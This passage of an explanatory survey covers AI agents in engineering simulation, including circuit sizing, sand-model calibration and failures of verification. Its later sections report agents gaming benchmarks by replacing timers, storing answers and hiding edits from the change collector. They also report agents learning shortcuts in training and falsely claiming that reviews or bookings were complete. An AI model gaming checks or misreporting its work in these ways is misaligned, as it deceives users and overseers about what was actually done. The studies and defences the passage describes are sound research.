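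With the original prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the simulator in 27.2% of its correct runs and 7.8% of its incorrect ones. The simulator may have helped the model find errors, but the model may also have used it more often on tasks it could already solve. Frequent checks were not enough for GLM-4.7, which compiled its code about six times per run and used the simulator in 97% of runs but got only 28% of the tasks right. Yubeaton and colleagues suggest that it repeated the checks without making good use of the results.

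### Leaving the numbers to an optimizer

Some design problems consist mostly of finding the right numbers. In an analog circuit such as an amplifier, the right size for each component depends on the sizes of the others, and the circuit has to work despite variations in manufacturing, supply voltage and temperature. In *PVTSizing 2.0* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent sets up the sizing problem and a numerical optimizer chooses the sizes.

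The designer provides the circuit and its tests. The agent prepares the settings, checks them against the requirements and asks the designer to approve them. It then starts the optimizer and monitors its progress but does not choose any sizes itself. At the end, it returns the sizes and measurements for the designer to review.

The optimizer converts each measurement *F* into a margin *h*. For a requirement with a minimum value *C*, this is:

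*h* = (*F* − *C*) / *s*

When the requirement is a maximum, the numerator is *C* − *F*. The scale *s* makes measurements in different units comparable. If an amplifier must have a gain of at least 60 decibels, a measured gain of 63 gives a positive margin and 57 a negative one. A design is acceptable only if every margin is zero or more under every condition. Most of the circuits had 45 conditions, which combined five manufacturing variants, three voltages and three temperatures.

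Simulating every candidate under all 45 conditions would be slow, so one neural network proposes sizes, another predicts how they will perform, and the optimizer simulates the promising candidates under selected conditions. Each condition may then have a candidate that passes it, even if no single candidate passes them all. The optimizer therefore tests a design under all 45 conditions before accepting it.

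Kong and colleagues ran the optimizer ten times on each of four circuits, with a limit of ten hours per run. It found an acceptable design in all 40 runs, compared with 38 for the earlier version of PVTSizing and 20 to 23 for five optimizers in a commercial design program. The successful runs took 0.54 hours on average, down from 3.96 for the earlier version. Both versions used about the same number of simulations, so most of the time saved came from the work between simulations, such as training the neural networks.

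A language model can also advise the optimizer. On an amplifier with 42 variables, the model suggested which components to adjust together, and the optimizer decided how far to adjust them. In one example, increasing a capacitor's value reduced noise under one condition but worsened another measurement under a different condition. The model suggested testing a second capacitor alongside it. Advice from GPT-6 Astra cut the average time from 1.21 to 0.73 hours and the number of simulations by 35%. Advice from GPT-5.6 Terra cut the average time by 19%, and advice from GPT-5.5 did not reduce it. Each figure comes from ten runs on this one circuit.

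Kong and colleagues did not test a model that chose the sizes itself, so the case for leaving them to an optimizer rests mostly on reasoning. That case is strongest when a problem has many interacting variables, purely numerical requirements, and a simulator that can score each attempt automatically. The amplifier had more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of sizes, and the optimizer needed about 250 rounds of search to find one that worked. A language model choosing the sizes would have to respond in every round, whereas GPT-6 Astra, as an adviser, answered an average of 6.4 requests per run.

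A model can reasonably choose the numbers when there are only a few and it can calculate them directly, as with the robot's release height for the taller box. A numerical optimizer can change only the variables someone has defined for it. It could have adjusted the thickness of the slender steel column, but it could not have added the braces unless they were already among those variables.

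## A complete case: calibrating a simulation of sand

In the amplifier example, a numerical optimizer chose the component sizes. Han and colleagues at Kyoto University had the language model itself choose the parameters of a sand simulation. The agent had to adjust them until the simulated specimen behaved like a real one in a laboratory test. The task combines documentation, live reads and a verification loop.

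### The test and the simulation

In PFC and YADE, the modeller has to set properties of the contacts between grains, such as friction, but measuring real grains doesn't give the right values. Coetzee and Scheffler (2022), in *The Calibration of DEM Parameters for the Bulk Modelling of Cohesive Materials*, explain that simulated grains are simpler than real ones, so the settings have to make up for the missing detail. Real grains have rough surfaces and irregular shapes that lock together, and the friction between smooth spheres has to stand in for both. Modellers therefore calibrate the settings by simulating a laboratory test, comparing the result with the real one, adjusting the settings and trying again. Nicușan, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *ACCES*, warn that a badly calibrated simulation can give wrong results that look sensible.

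The laboratory test was a drained triaxial compression test on dense Toyoura sand, published in 1984. A machine presses down on the specimen while a constant pressure, here 98 kPa, holds its sides. "Drained" means that water can flow in and out, so the volume of the specimen can change. The agent had to match three results:

| Quantity | Meaning | Laboratory value | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | Extra vertical pressure divided by the fraction by which the specimen has shortened, at half the peak pressure | 52.5 MPa | 25% |
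| Strength | The most extra vertical pressure the specimen carries | 403 kPa | 10% |
| Dilatancy | How fast the volume grows as the specimen shortens, at the peak pressure | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Dilatancy occurs because tightly packed grains have to climb over each other to move. A value of 0.67 means the volume grows by 0.67% for each further 1% the specimen shortens.

The tolerance for stiffness is wide because the laboratory value is uncertain. At half the peak pressure, the specimen had shortened by only about 0.4%, and Han and colleagues had to read that figure from the steep start of a printed curve. A small error in the reading changes the calculated stiffness substantially.

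The agent could change four parameters. Porosity is the share of the specimen that is empty space, and the contact modulus sets how stiff the contacts are. Sliding friction resists grains slipping past each other. Rolling friction resists rolling, which compensates for spheres rolling more easily than real grains. Everything else stayed fixed, including the number of spheres (5,000) and their size (ten times that of the sand grains).

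### The score *J*

A single score summarizes each attempt:

*J* = max(|*e*₁| / *τ*₁, |*e*₂| / *τ*₂, |*e*₃| / *τ*₃)

Each *e* is the error in one of the three quantities, and *τ* is its tolerance. Dividing each error by its tolerance puts all three on the same scale, and *J* is the largest of these ratios. (The earlier *J*(*y*), which multiplied pass-or-fail checks together, is a different score.) The agent succeeded if *J* was 1 or less, meaning all three quantities were within tolerance in the same simulation. It had to stop at the first success. It had up to eight hours and 12 submissions, each of which sent a script to the program to run in the background.

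### Twelve lookups and eighteen trials

The PFC session used Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. The modeller described the task in an opening message and wrote nothing more.

In the first ten minutes, the agent made twelve calls to the documentation tools (the keyword search and browser described earlier). Among other things, it looked up the contact model, the commands that control the walls and the time step. The replies totaled 12,882 tokens.

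Between lookups, the agent ran 18 small trials without being told to, most of them on models of one or two grains. Some tested whether PFC accepted a command. Others measured what a command did, such as how stiff a contact became at a given modulus. Five returned the errors mentioned earlier, and the agent fixed each one on its next try. In one, the agent called `itasca.cycle(20000)` to advance the simulation by 20,000 steps, but that function only reports the step number. In another, it left out a setting it had used in earlier trials, and the error message named the missing command.

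The agent then wrote one script to prepare specimens and another to compress them. Its first submission prepared 14 specimens, with porosities from 0.380 to 0.445, so that each later simulation could start from one of them.

### From an impossible result to *J* = 0.79

The table shows the five simulated tests. The error columns give each error divided by its tolerance, and a plus sign means the result was too high.

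| Test | Porosity | Contact modulus (MPa) | Sliding friction | Rolling friction | Stiffness error | Strength error | Dilatancy error | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | | | | Invalid |
| 2 | 0.385 | 180 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.44 | −0.97 | +2.69 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 0.395 | 180 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.29 | +0.63 | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.23 | +0.18 | +1.31 | 1.31 |
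| 5 | 0.410 | 220 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.79 | +0.21 | +0.61 | 0.79 |

The agent took its starting values from soil mechanics. It used a known relation between strength and dilatancy to estimate a sliding friction near 0.5, and it set the contact modulus to about twice the target stiffness.

The first test gave an impossible result. The sand was five times too strong and its dilatancy was negative, meaning it was shrinking when it should have been expanding. The agent checked the sideways pressure recorded by its script before blaming the parameters, and found it had risen to six times the intended value. The side walls were supposed to move outward as the sand expanded, to keep the pressure constant. But the agent's script limited their speed, and they reached that limit when the specimen had shortened by only 1%. The agent declared the test invalid and raised the limit.

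None of the three target quantities could have revealed this fault. An optimizer given only those numbers would have used them to adjust friction and porosity, possibly in the wrong direction.

In test 2, the sideways pressure stayed within 1.1% of its target, so the score was meaningful. Stiffness was 11% too high, which is 0.44 of its 25% tolerance. Strength was 9.7% too low, or 0.97 of its 10% tolerance. Dilatancy was 0.94 instead of 0.67, an error of about 0.27, or 2.69 times its tolerance of 0.10 when calculated from unrounded values. *J* is the largest of these three ratios, so it was 2.69.

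The agent then chose a looser packing to reduce dilatancy and doubled the rolling friction to restore strength, which brought *J* down to 1.25. In test 4 it loosened the packing only slightly, and dilatancy barely changed. *J* rose to 1.31 even though strength was closer to its target, because *J* measures only the worst error. A larger step in test 5 brought all three quantities within tolerance, and the agent stopped. The final stiffness was still about 20% too low, which passed only because the tolerance was wide.

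The session used six of the 12 submissions. The modeller never had to stop the agent or edit a file.

### Two commands the agent was not told about

The modeller typed two commands at PFC's console without mentioning them in the conversation, to see whether the agent would notice them in its tool results.

During test 1, the modeller listed the details of three grains. The agent noted that this only read the model and would not affect the simulation.

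Between tests 3 and 4, the modeller replaced the model in memory with a saved one from test 1. The agent learned of this when it submitted test 4. It worked out that the change did not affect the test, because the script began by loading its own specimen. It also checked the saved curves from tests 2 and 3 for gaps and uneven steps, and found none.

The agent then added the guard mentioned earlier to the script for test 5. During the test, the script compared PFC's step counter with the number of steps it had requested, and would have stopped if they differed.

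This is a good example of an agent using information about a shared program, but the test involved only two typed commands, neither of which did any damage.

### The same sand in YADE

Han and colleagues repeated the task in YADE with the same agent and model. After six lookups and twelve trials, the agent succeeded on the sixth set of parameters, with *J* = 0.86. It used only three submissions because it tested three sets of parameters in each of two scripts.

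PFC and YADE use the same contact law but define its parameters differently. For two grains of equal radius *r*, the stiffness of a contact with modulus *E* is *πEr*/2 in PFC and *Er* in YADE. To get the same contact in YADE, the modulus has to be *π*/2, or about 1.6, times the PFC value, and the rolling friction has to be half the PFC value. Someone who copied the PFC values into YADE would make the contacts about a third too soft and double their resistance to rolling, and nothing in those values would trigger an error.

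After conversion, the two results are similar. Both have a sliding friction of 0.5 and, in YADE's terms, a rolling friction of 0.35, but the contact modulus is 350 MPa for the PFC result and 250 MPa for the YADE one. The simulated sand reached its peak strength after shortening by 5.5% in PFC and 3.5% in YADE, while the real sand peaked at 6.3%. Both simulations passed because *J* doesn't depend on where the peak occurs.

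### Seven models, three sessions each

In the next experiment, seven language models attempted the YADE task in the same harness, an open-source program called OpenCode. Each model had three sessions, and nobody intervened. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest result across the three sessions.

| Model | Sessions that succeeded | Final *J* | Submissions | Cost per session (US$) |
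|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 3 | 0.59–0.95 | 3–4 | 1.69–1.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 of 3 | 0.53–0.99 | 3–8 | 0.36–0.64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 of 3 | 0.65–0.83 | 2–5 | 1.93–3.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 of 3 | 0.83–1.31 | 6–12 | 2.63–4.93 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3 of 3 | 0.53–0.82 | 3–5 | 3.74–6.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | 0.58–0.87 | 6–10 | 0.73–1.81 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 3 | 0.07–0.74 | 6–7 | 0.10–0.13 |

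Twenty of the 21 sessions succeeded, so the PFC result was not limited to one model. The experiment is too small to rank the models, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The final scores can't be used to rank them either, because an agent had to stop as soon as *J* reached 1 or less, and how far below 1 it landed was partly luck.

The cheapest model cost about a fiftieth as much as the most expensive and succeeded every time. It made more of the recorded mistakes than most of the others but corrected them within the budget.

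The agents calibrated the simulation in different ways. In ten sessions the agent used YADE's built-in controller for the walls, and in the other eleven it wrote its own. The agents changed the parameter set 62 times, altering one parameter in 19 of those changes and several in the other 43. Yet 19 of the 21 final sets fell in one region, which covered between 15% and 38% of the allowed range for each parameter. Han and colleagues conclude that the targets and the mechanics of the sand determine which final parameters a session can reach.

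That may be only part of the reason. One GPT-6.1 Sol session met all three targets with a sliding friction of 0.90, while the 19 similar sets had values between 0.42 and 0.57. The targets therefore allow very different friction values. The models may have agreed on friction partly because they had all learned the same soil mechanics and started their searches near 0.5.

Operating the tools takes much less ability than calibrating the sand. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model running on an ordinary processor, used the same execution tools to run a YADE script, read the state of the simulation partway through and stop the run. It did not attempt the calibration.

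### Mistakes and how the agents found them

The records of the 21 sessions contain several kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Sessions | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units: pressure in pascals in a column meant for kilopascals | 3 | A peak of 900,000 kPa |
| Reversed sign for the volume change or the wall pressure | 2 | Negative dilatancy, or negative wall pressure during preparation |
| Wrong type of argument, or a name that doesn't exist | 7 | YADE's error message |
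| Loading walls that did not move | 3 | A wall speed of zero, or a curve in which the specimen never shortened |
| Sideways pressure that drifted from its target | 3 | A live read, or the recorded pressure afterwards |

YADE returned an error only for the wrong arguments and names. In the other cases the script ran, and the agent had to recognise that a number made no sense, such as a peak of 900,000 kPa, which is more than 2,000 times the laboratory value. The same symptom can also have different causes. Negative dilatancy, for example, came from a reversed sign in one of these sessions and from the limit on wall speed in PFC.

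Reading the simulation while it ran helped agents catch mistakes early. GPT-6.1 Sol made the same mistake with the loading walls in all three sessions. In two, it read the wall speed at the start of the test, got zero, stopped the simulation and corrected the controller. In the third, it found the problem only from the curve. In a Kimi K3 session, the agent counted the contacts between grains during compression and found an average of 1.85 per grain, with half the grains touching fewer than two others. A dense specimen should have several contacts per grain, so the agent stopped the run. In total, agents stopped a simulation this way in eight sessions, across five models.

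These were mostly large errors, and the records can't show how many smaller ones the agents missed. If the sideways pressure had been 10% too high throughout a test, the specimen would have seemed about 10% too strong, because the strength of sand rises roughly in proportion to that pressure. The agent might have lowered the friction to compensate, reached *J* ≤ 1, and reported wrong parameters.

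### The session that never opened the manual

Only Kimi K3's second session failed. The agent never called the documentation tools, and it lost five of its 12 submissions to wrong calls before it obtained a curve. It used the remaining seven and finished at *J* = 1.31. Kimi K3 succeeded in its other two sessions, where it consulted the documentation four and seven times.

Skipping the manual could well have caused the failure, since the wrong calls used up much of the budget. But one session can't establish this. If reading the manual made no difference and one of the 21 sessions failed at random, the chance that it was the one that skipped the manual would be one in 21. Among Kimi K3's sessions alone, the chance would be one in three. It is also easy to find something unusual about a failed session after the fact.

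The agent may also have searched poorly. Its seven remaining submissions might have been enough, since several models succeeded with five or fewer in total, and it ended with a sliding friction of 0.70, well outside the usual region. Agents that did read the manual still made wrong calls, including Kimi K3 in its first session. A proper test would run many sessions with the documentation tools and many without them, using the same models and budget.

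### Fewer simulations than other methods?

The agent in PFC needed five simulated tests, which is very few for this kind of work. Nicușan and colleagues note that trying ten values for each of six parameters would take a million simulations. They cite one study that used 300 simulations to train a neural network for calibration, and another that used 2,000 to calibrate five parameters with a Bayesian method. Their own program, which uses an evolutionary algorithm, calibrated four parameters in 144 simulations.

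These figures come from different problems with different standards of success. The agent could stop once three numbers were within fairly wide tolerances, whereas the evolutionary algorithm searched for the best match it could find.

Closer comparisons exist for other kinds of simulation. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) calibrated models used in cost-effectiveness analysis, where clinical knowledge limits which parameter values are plausible. In tests without those limits, a language model needed 16 runs and a Bayesian optimizer needed 110, and the language model's error was substantially lower. *SimulCost* (2026) found a smaller advantage on physics simulations when each method had up to ten rounds. At low accuracy, five language models succeeded in 76% of cases on average, compared with 74% for Bayesian optimization. At high accuracy, the rates were 73% and 63%.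 The language models' performance also varied less between simulators.

An agent may save the most computing time when each simulation is slow and it can learn something from a quicker test first. In *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026), an agent can use a fast approximation to narrow down some of the parameters before it runs a full simulation. The small trials in PFC served a similar purpose, but they tested the commands rather than the parameters.

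Han and colleagues did not run an optimizer on the sand, so it is unclear how many simulations an optimizer would have needed. They also did not compare the agent's time or results with those of human modellers. They note that a fair comparison would need several people to work on the same task.

### What three numbers leave out

All of these sessions involved one sand, one laboratory test and three scored numbers. The score does not measure the shape of the curve before and after the peak, including how the sand weakens after reaching its peak strength. The modeller also did much of the thinking in advance by choosing the contact law, the targets, the tolerances and the range for each parameter.

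Fitting four parameters to three targets adds to the uncertainty. A change in one parameter can cancel a change in another, which is how a sliding friction of 0.90 could pass. Coetzee and Scheffler warn that calibrating several parameters against a single experiment can't guarantee a unique answer, and recommend combining experiments.

A further check is to use the calibrated parameters to predict something that was not used in the calibration. Nicușan and colleagues calibrated their simulation using only pictures of the surface of a powder in a rotating drum. Its predictions closely matched measured speeds inside the drum and the powder's behaviour in two other machines. For the Toyoura sand, a similar check could repeat the test at a different sideways pressure. The parameter sets with sliding frictions of 0.5 and 0.90 might then give different results, and a laboratory measurement could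 show which was closer.

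## When a passed check is wrong

One session of the sand calibration passed with an unusual friction value because none of its three measurements could rule it out. An agent can also report success when the program has written no usable file, when the check contains the same misunderstanding as the edit, or when the agent has found a way around the check or never ran it. In each case the user gets the same message as after a real success.

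### Faulty exports and previews

Yang and colleagues, who built the command-line wrappers for Blender and GIMP, list several faults that recurred across programs. In one, the program exits normally but produces nothing useful. A person would notice that an exported image is blank, but an agent may receive only a file path and an exit code of zero. To catch this, their tests read the file's first few bytes, which identify its format, and then check its content, such as the pixels of an image or the length of a video.

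The GIMP wrapper's guard, as printed, tests only whether a file exists at the expected path. If an earlier export left a file there, the guard would pass even if the new export wrote nothing. Deleting the old file before each export would prevent this.

An edit can also disappear between the project and the export. A command might add a video filter to the project file even though the rendering step has no instruction for it. An agent that queries the project will find the filter, but the exported video won't have it. The agent can detect the loss only by examining the exported video. Yang and colleagues recommend adding the missing instruction or documenting that the filter exists only in the project.

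The third fault is a preview that doesn't show the real project, perhaps because it comes from a simplified renderer. In the Blender wrapper, Blender itself renders each preview, and the wrapper stores a fingerprint of the project so it can detect later changes. If a scene has no camera or light, the wrapper adds one for the preview. An agent could then conclude that the scene is well lit when the final render would be dark, so the preview has to record these additions. Yang and colleagues don't report how often these faults occur or how much the remedies help.

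### Checks that measure too little

A complete file in the right format can still contain the wrong design. *ChipArc* (2026) measured how often this happens with circuits. Its agents write Verilog and stop when a design passes the tests in the CVDP benchmark. These tests try only some possible inputs, so the developers compared many of the passing designs with a reference, such as the original circuit or a second design for the same task. In most of these comparisons, a formal tool searched for inputs that would make the two designs behave differently within 20 clock cycles. The developers then checked each difference against the specification.

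At least 31 of the 448 passing designs (7%) were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because only 216 had a reference to compare with. One agent failed to fix the bug in a circuit that receives network packets, and the circuit flagged every valid packet as an error. A stopwatch passed its randomized test by luck, then failed 21 times when the developers repeated the test with 40 different seeds.

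They also measured the tests themselves, by making one small change to a working design and seeing whether the tests rejected it:

mutation score = changed designs that the tests reject / changed designs that behave differently

CVDP's tests caught 74% of small random errors, and those of another benchmark, ChipBench, caught 93%. CVDP's tests therefore wrongly accepted 26% of these errors, though an agent's own errors may be easier or harder to catch. Some tests held each input steady for several cycles, so they missed faults that depend on quick changes. Six tests could not fail at all, including one that compared its model of the circuit with itself.

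Other tests are weaker still. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined the tests that came with a set of circuit projects and found that the median project had a single assertion, a statement that checks whether a value is what it should be. Of the generated code that compiled, 95% to 97% also passed, so passing tests like these tells us very little beyond the fact that the code compiles.

Synthesis, which turns Verilog into logic cells, can also succeed on a wrong design. The synthesis tool removes any logic that doesn't affect an output, so a badly wrong design can become an empty circuit without causing an error. *VeriLadder* (2026) shows examples. Rejecting every design with no cells would catch them, but it would also reject a correct design that only connects inputs to outputs.

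Scientific programs have similar problems. *Omokage* (2026) tested agents on writing fast numerical programs for graphics processors (GPUs). After further investigating 67 programs that had passed, its developers failed 28 of them. Half of these gave wrong results on inputs the task allowed, and the other half had faults such as crashing or never finishing. One program handled most grids correctly but stopped too early on a grid of 2000 by 1501 points.

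### One misunderstanding in both the edit and the check

Suppose the user in the bolt-hole example is looking at the back of the bracket, so their right is the drawing's left. The agent moves the hole from 18.5 mm to 20.5 mm, although the user wanted 16.5 mm. It then writes a check that the hole is 20.5 mm from the edge. The measurement is accurate, so the check passes every time the agent runs it.

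Misunderstandings like this can make a good check much less useful. Suppose half of a model's wrong edits come from misreading the request. Its own checks accept all of those, but only 2% of its other wrong edits. The overall false-acceptance rate is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51. In the earlier example, where 30% of attempts were right and the check rejected 5% of right results, the share of accepted results that are right would fall from 95% to 44%.

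Having a second model write the check helps only if that model works from the request. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, one model prepares each task and another writes the check. In an early version, the second model could see the first one's scripts, and some of its checks didn't test whether the task had been done. One set a variable called `chart_verified` to true and awarded points because it was true. Another gave points for any file with the right name, even an empty one. The developers then hid the scripts from the second model and added a program that rejects checks containing known patterns of this kind, though it can't catch patterns that nobody has listed.

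The agent and the checker can also share an error that comes from a tool. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a document research system used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The tools worked correctly, but the text they returned left out facts such as a limit on the number of results. An agent could mistake a shortened list for a complete one, and a model checking its answer against the same list had no evidence of the error. In one test, the checking models accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90. After Jeffries added the missing facts to the tool's output, the models rejected the wrong answers 90 times out of 90.

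A CAD query that returns only the first 50 holes in a plate should also give the total number. Otherwise both the agent and its checker may conclude that a plate with 80 holes has 50. Including the total adds only a few words to each reply, but somebody first has to notice that it is missing.

### Gaming the measurement

An agent can also raise its score without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) asked agents to write GPU programs that run as fast as possible. Its developers rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for exploiting how the benchmark measured speed or correctness. The table shows the four most common exploits.

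| Method | Share of all submissions (%) | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 6.4 | Calculated with less precise numbers, then converted the result back |
| Altered timer | 3.3 | Replaced the function that reports the running time |
| Hidden work | 2.5 | Did the calculation where the timer did not record it |
| Stored answers | 1.6 | Saved results during the correctness check and reused them during timing |

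Some of these methods are more serious than others. Lower precision can be a reasonable engineering choice if the user agrees to it, but nobody would want a false running time. The agents gamed the measurement in about 8% of submissions, excluding the precision cases.

Agents can exploit the test data as well. One *Omokage* task was to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The developers had generated the network at random, and it happened to contain so many zero-length links that every distance was zero. Four models exploited this with programs that ran at 24 to 78 times the benchmark's speed bound.

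In another task, five models replaced a general method for solving equations with a faster one that works well only for certain matrices. The task description specified matrices of this kind, so this was arguably a sensible use of the specification. The developers counted both cases as reward hacking and changed the inputs. When they reran all the agents, only one program for these two tasks beat the bound, by using lower precision.

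Attempts were much rarer in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks. Models read the records of all 2,912 runs by 14 agents, and people checked every attempt included in the count. There were attempts in 38 runs (1.3%), and the worst model's rate was 5.3%. One agent tried to hide changes it had made outside the permitted folders by editing the program that collected its changes. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that these agents behaved better, because *OWE-Bench* counted runs while *SOL-ExecBench* counted submissions. *SOL-ExecBench* also scored submissions on speed, which may give an agent more to gain from a shortcut.

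*SpecBench* (2026) looked for the same problem in 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. The leading agents passed almost all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

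The developers treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but ordinary bugs in how features interact could also cause it. Either way, passing the visible tests is weaker evidence about a large program than about a small one.

### When checks become rewards

Developers also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, earns a reward when an attempt passes the check, and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempt that were rewarded. Suppose honest attempts pass 10% of the time, and one attempt in 100 uses a shortcut that always passes. The 99 honest attempts produce about ten passes and the shortcut produces one, so the shortcut makes up 1% of attempts but about 9% of rewarded ones. Repeated training can make the shortcut common.

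*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six shortcuts that appeared in training. The model was supposed to write new GPU routines, known as kernels. In some attempts it called the existing routine instead. In others it wrote a kernel that only copied its input, or ran a kernel and ignored the result. All of these can give the right output, so the check has to establish that the new kernel did the computation as well as compare outputs.

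*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines a subtler case, in which the model exploits a weakness in the checking program without changing the program itself. In one kind of task, the model must infer a general rule from examples. If the checker tests the rule only on those same examples, a list of their correct answers would also pass, even though it would be useless for new cases.

A coding agent trained on real projects may also pass the tests by finding the published solution online or in the project's history. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists downloading the published fix among the shortcuts that can earn a reward, along with writing code that handles only the visible test cases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes measures to prevent such shortcuts. The developers removed later history from the projects and tested each solution in a separate environment. A second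 model then examined every solution that passed, and those it judged to be hacks received no reward. The report gives no figures for how well these measures worked, and training will still reward any shortcut that the second model misses.

### Claims about checks that never ran

A user who relies on the agent's final message also has to know whether it describes what the agent did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent booking flights had to look at the page after each step. It twice announced success without looking. It then added the flights to a calendar as "confirmed" and told the user the booking was complete, although it had never seen a confirmation.

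Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how common such claims are. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with 20 runs per task. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. All the files for a task fitted in the model's context window. They used the tool-call log to determine which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had read even one line unique to that file.

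In 67.9% of runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The table gives the results for some of the models, as percentages of all their runs.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Claimed a full review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
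| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had covered every file missed 32%. Requiring agents to delegate part of the work to other agents raised coverage, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

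These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The tasks also involved reading files, and an agent may be more or less truthful about whether it ran a simulation.

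Some laboratories publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to the consultancy Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's card for Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 misled the user in 40% of its review runs. The two tests use different tasks and count different things, so both figures can be right, but a low rate in a laboratory's own test does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

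Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model released as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. It also describes the model as less honest under pressure. The model more often follows instructions to state something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low.

Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI traced to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, though the rate might have been higher without that training.

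A much easier remedy works when a tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents responded to a failure by making up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Whether they did so depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply marked the call as failed. Adding a prompt sentence that named a failure state cut the rate about tenfold. A simulation tool should therefore return an explicit failure rather than an empty list. This doesn't help when the tool hasn't detected the failure, as with a program that exits normally without writing a file.

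### Keeping checks out of the agent's reach

The most direct defence against tampering is to run the final check somewhere the agent can't change it. *OWE-Bench* graded with its own clean copy of the source and the checking code, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Isolation doesn't close gaps in what the check measures, however, and eight of the 38 attempts earned points by other means until reviewers set their scores to zero.

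*Multi-step SWE* (2026) takes more precautions because its grader has to run code that the agent wrote. The grader rebuilds the program from source, hides the expected outputs from the program, and stops the agent's processes before calculating the score. If fewer tests run than the test set declares, the score is zero. A rule like this would have caught the outdated command that ran no tests but still reported success.

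The order of the checks matters when a score rewards a smaller or faster design. The easiest way to shrink a circuit is to remove something it needs. *GateTruth* (2026) therefore tests each circuit's function first and gives a score of zero if it fails. Only then does it compare the circuit with a sound reference design:

*r* = (reference area / area × reference delay / delay × reference power / power)^(1/3)

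score = 100 × min(*r*, 1.5) / 1.5

A design that matches the reference on all three measures scores 67, and one that halves the area without changing delay or power has *r* = 1.26 and scores 84. The cap at 1.5 limits how much an agent can gain from an extreme value, and the agent may not change the tests or the timing limits. But if the functional tests have gaps, an agent can still raise its score by removing whatever they don't cover.

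Testing a part inside the complete program can fix some of these problems. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each new GPU routine inside a working AI application and measures the application's speed and accuracy. A routine that returns a stored answer will soon cause errors, because the application uses its output thousands of times with changing data. The timer runs in a separate process that the routine can't access. Running the full application takes more computing than testing one routine, and an error too small to affect the application's accuracy would still pass.

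The checker should also calculate important values itself. Son and colleagues hid the evaluation files and raw logs from their CAD agent, but their checker still looked in the agent's own files for values such as the mass. A checker that accepts the agent's stated mass will also accept a wrong one. Calculating the mass from the part's volume and the material's density avoids this, as long as the file specifies the right material.

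### Hidden tests and second measurements

Hidden tests can catch errors that visible ones miss, but people have to write them. *ChipArc*'s developers wrote new tests based on the faults they had found and confirmed that these caught 25 of 34 wrong designs, including three from a second run. Catching most of the other nine would have required something the testing system couldn't provide, such as two clocks or an input sequence about 90,000 cycles long. On the main set of 92 tasks, three added tests lowered *ChipArc*'s average from 88.7 passes to 87.3. The new tests target mistakes made by *ChipArc*'s own agents, so they may miss those made by other systems.

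A different method of checking can find faults that nobody thought to test for. The agents had also designed an encryption circuit that passed all its tests. After finishing a job, the circuit ignored a new start signal that lasted only one clock cycle. The tests missed this because they always left a longer gap between jobs. A formal tool, which checks every permitted sequence of inputs up to a set length, found a 12-step sequence that exposed the fault, and an eight-line change fixed it. Such a tool can't find faults that take longer than the set length to appear, and it needs a precise statement of what the circuit should do.

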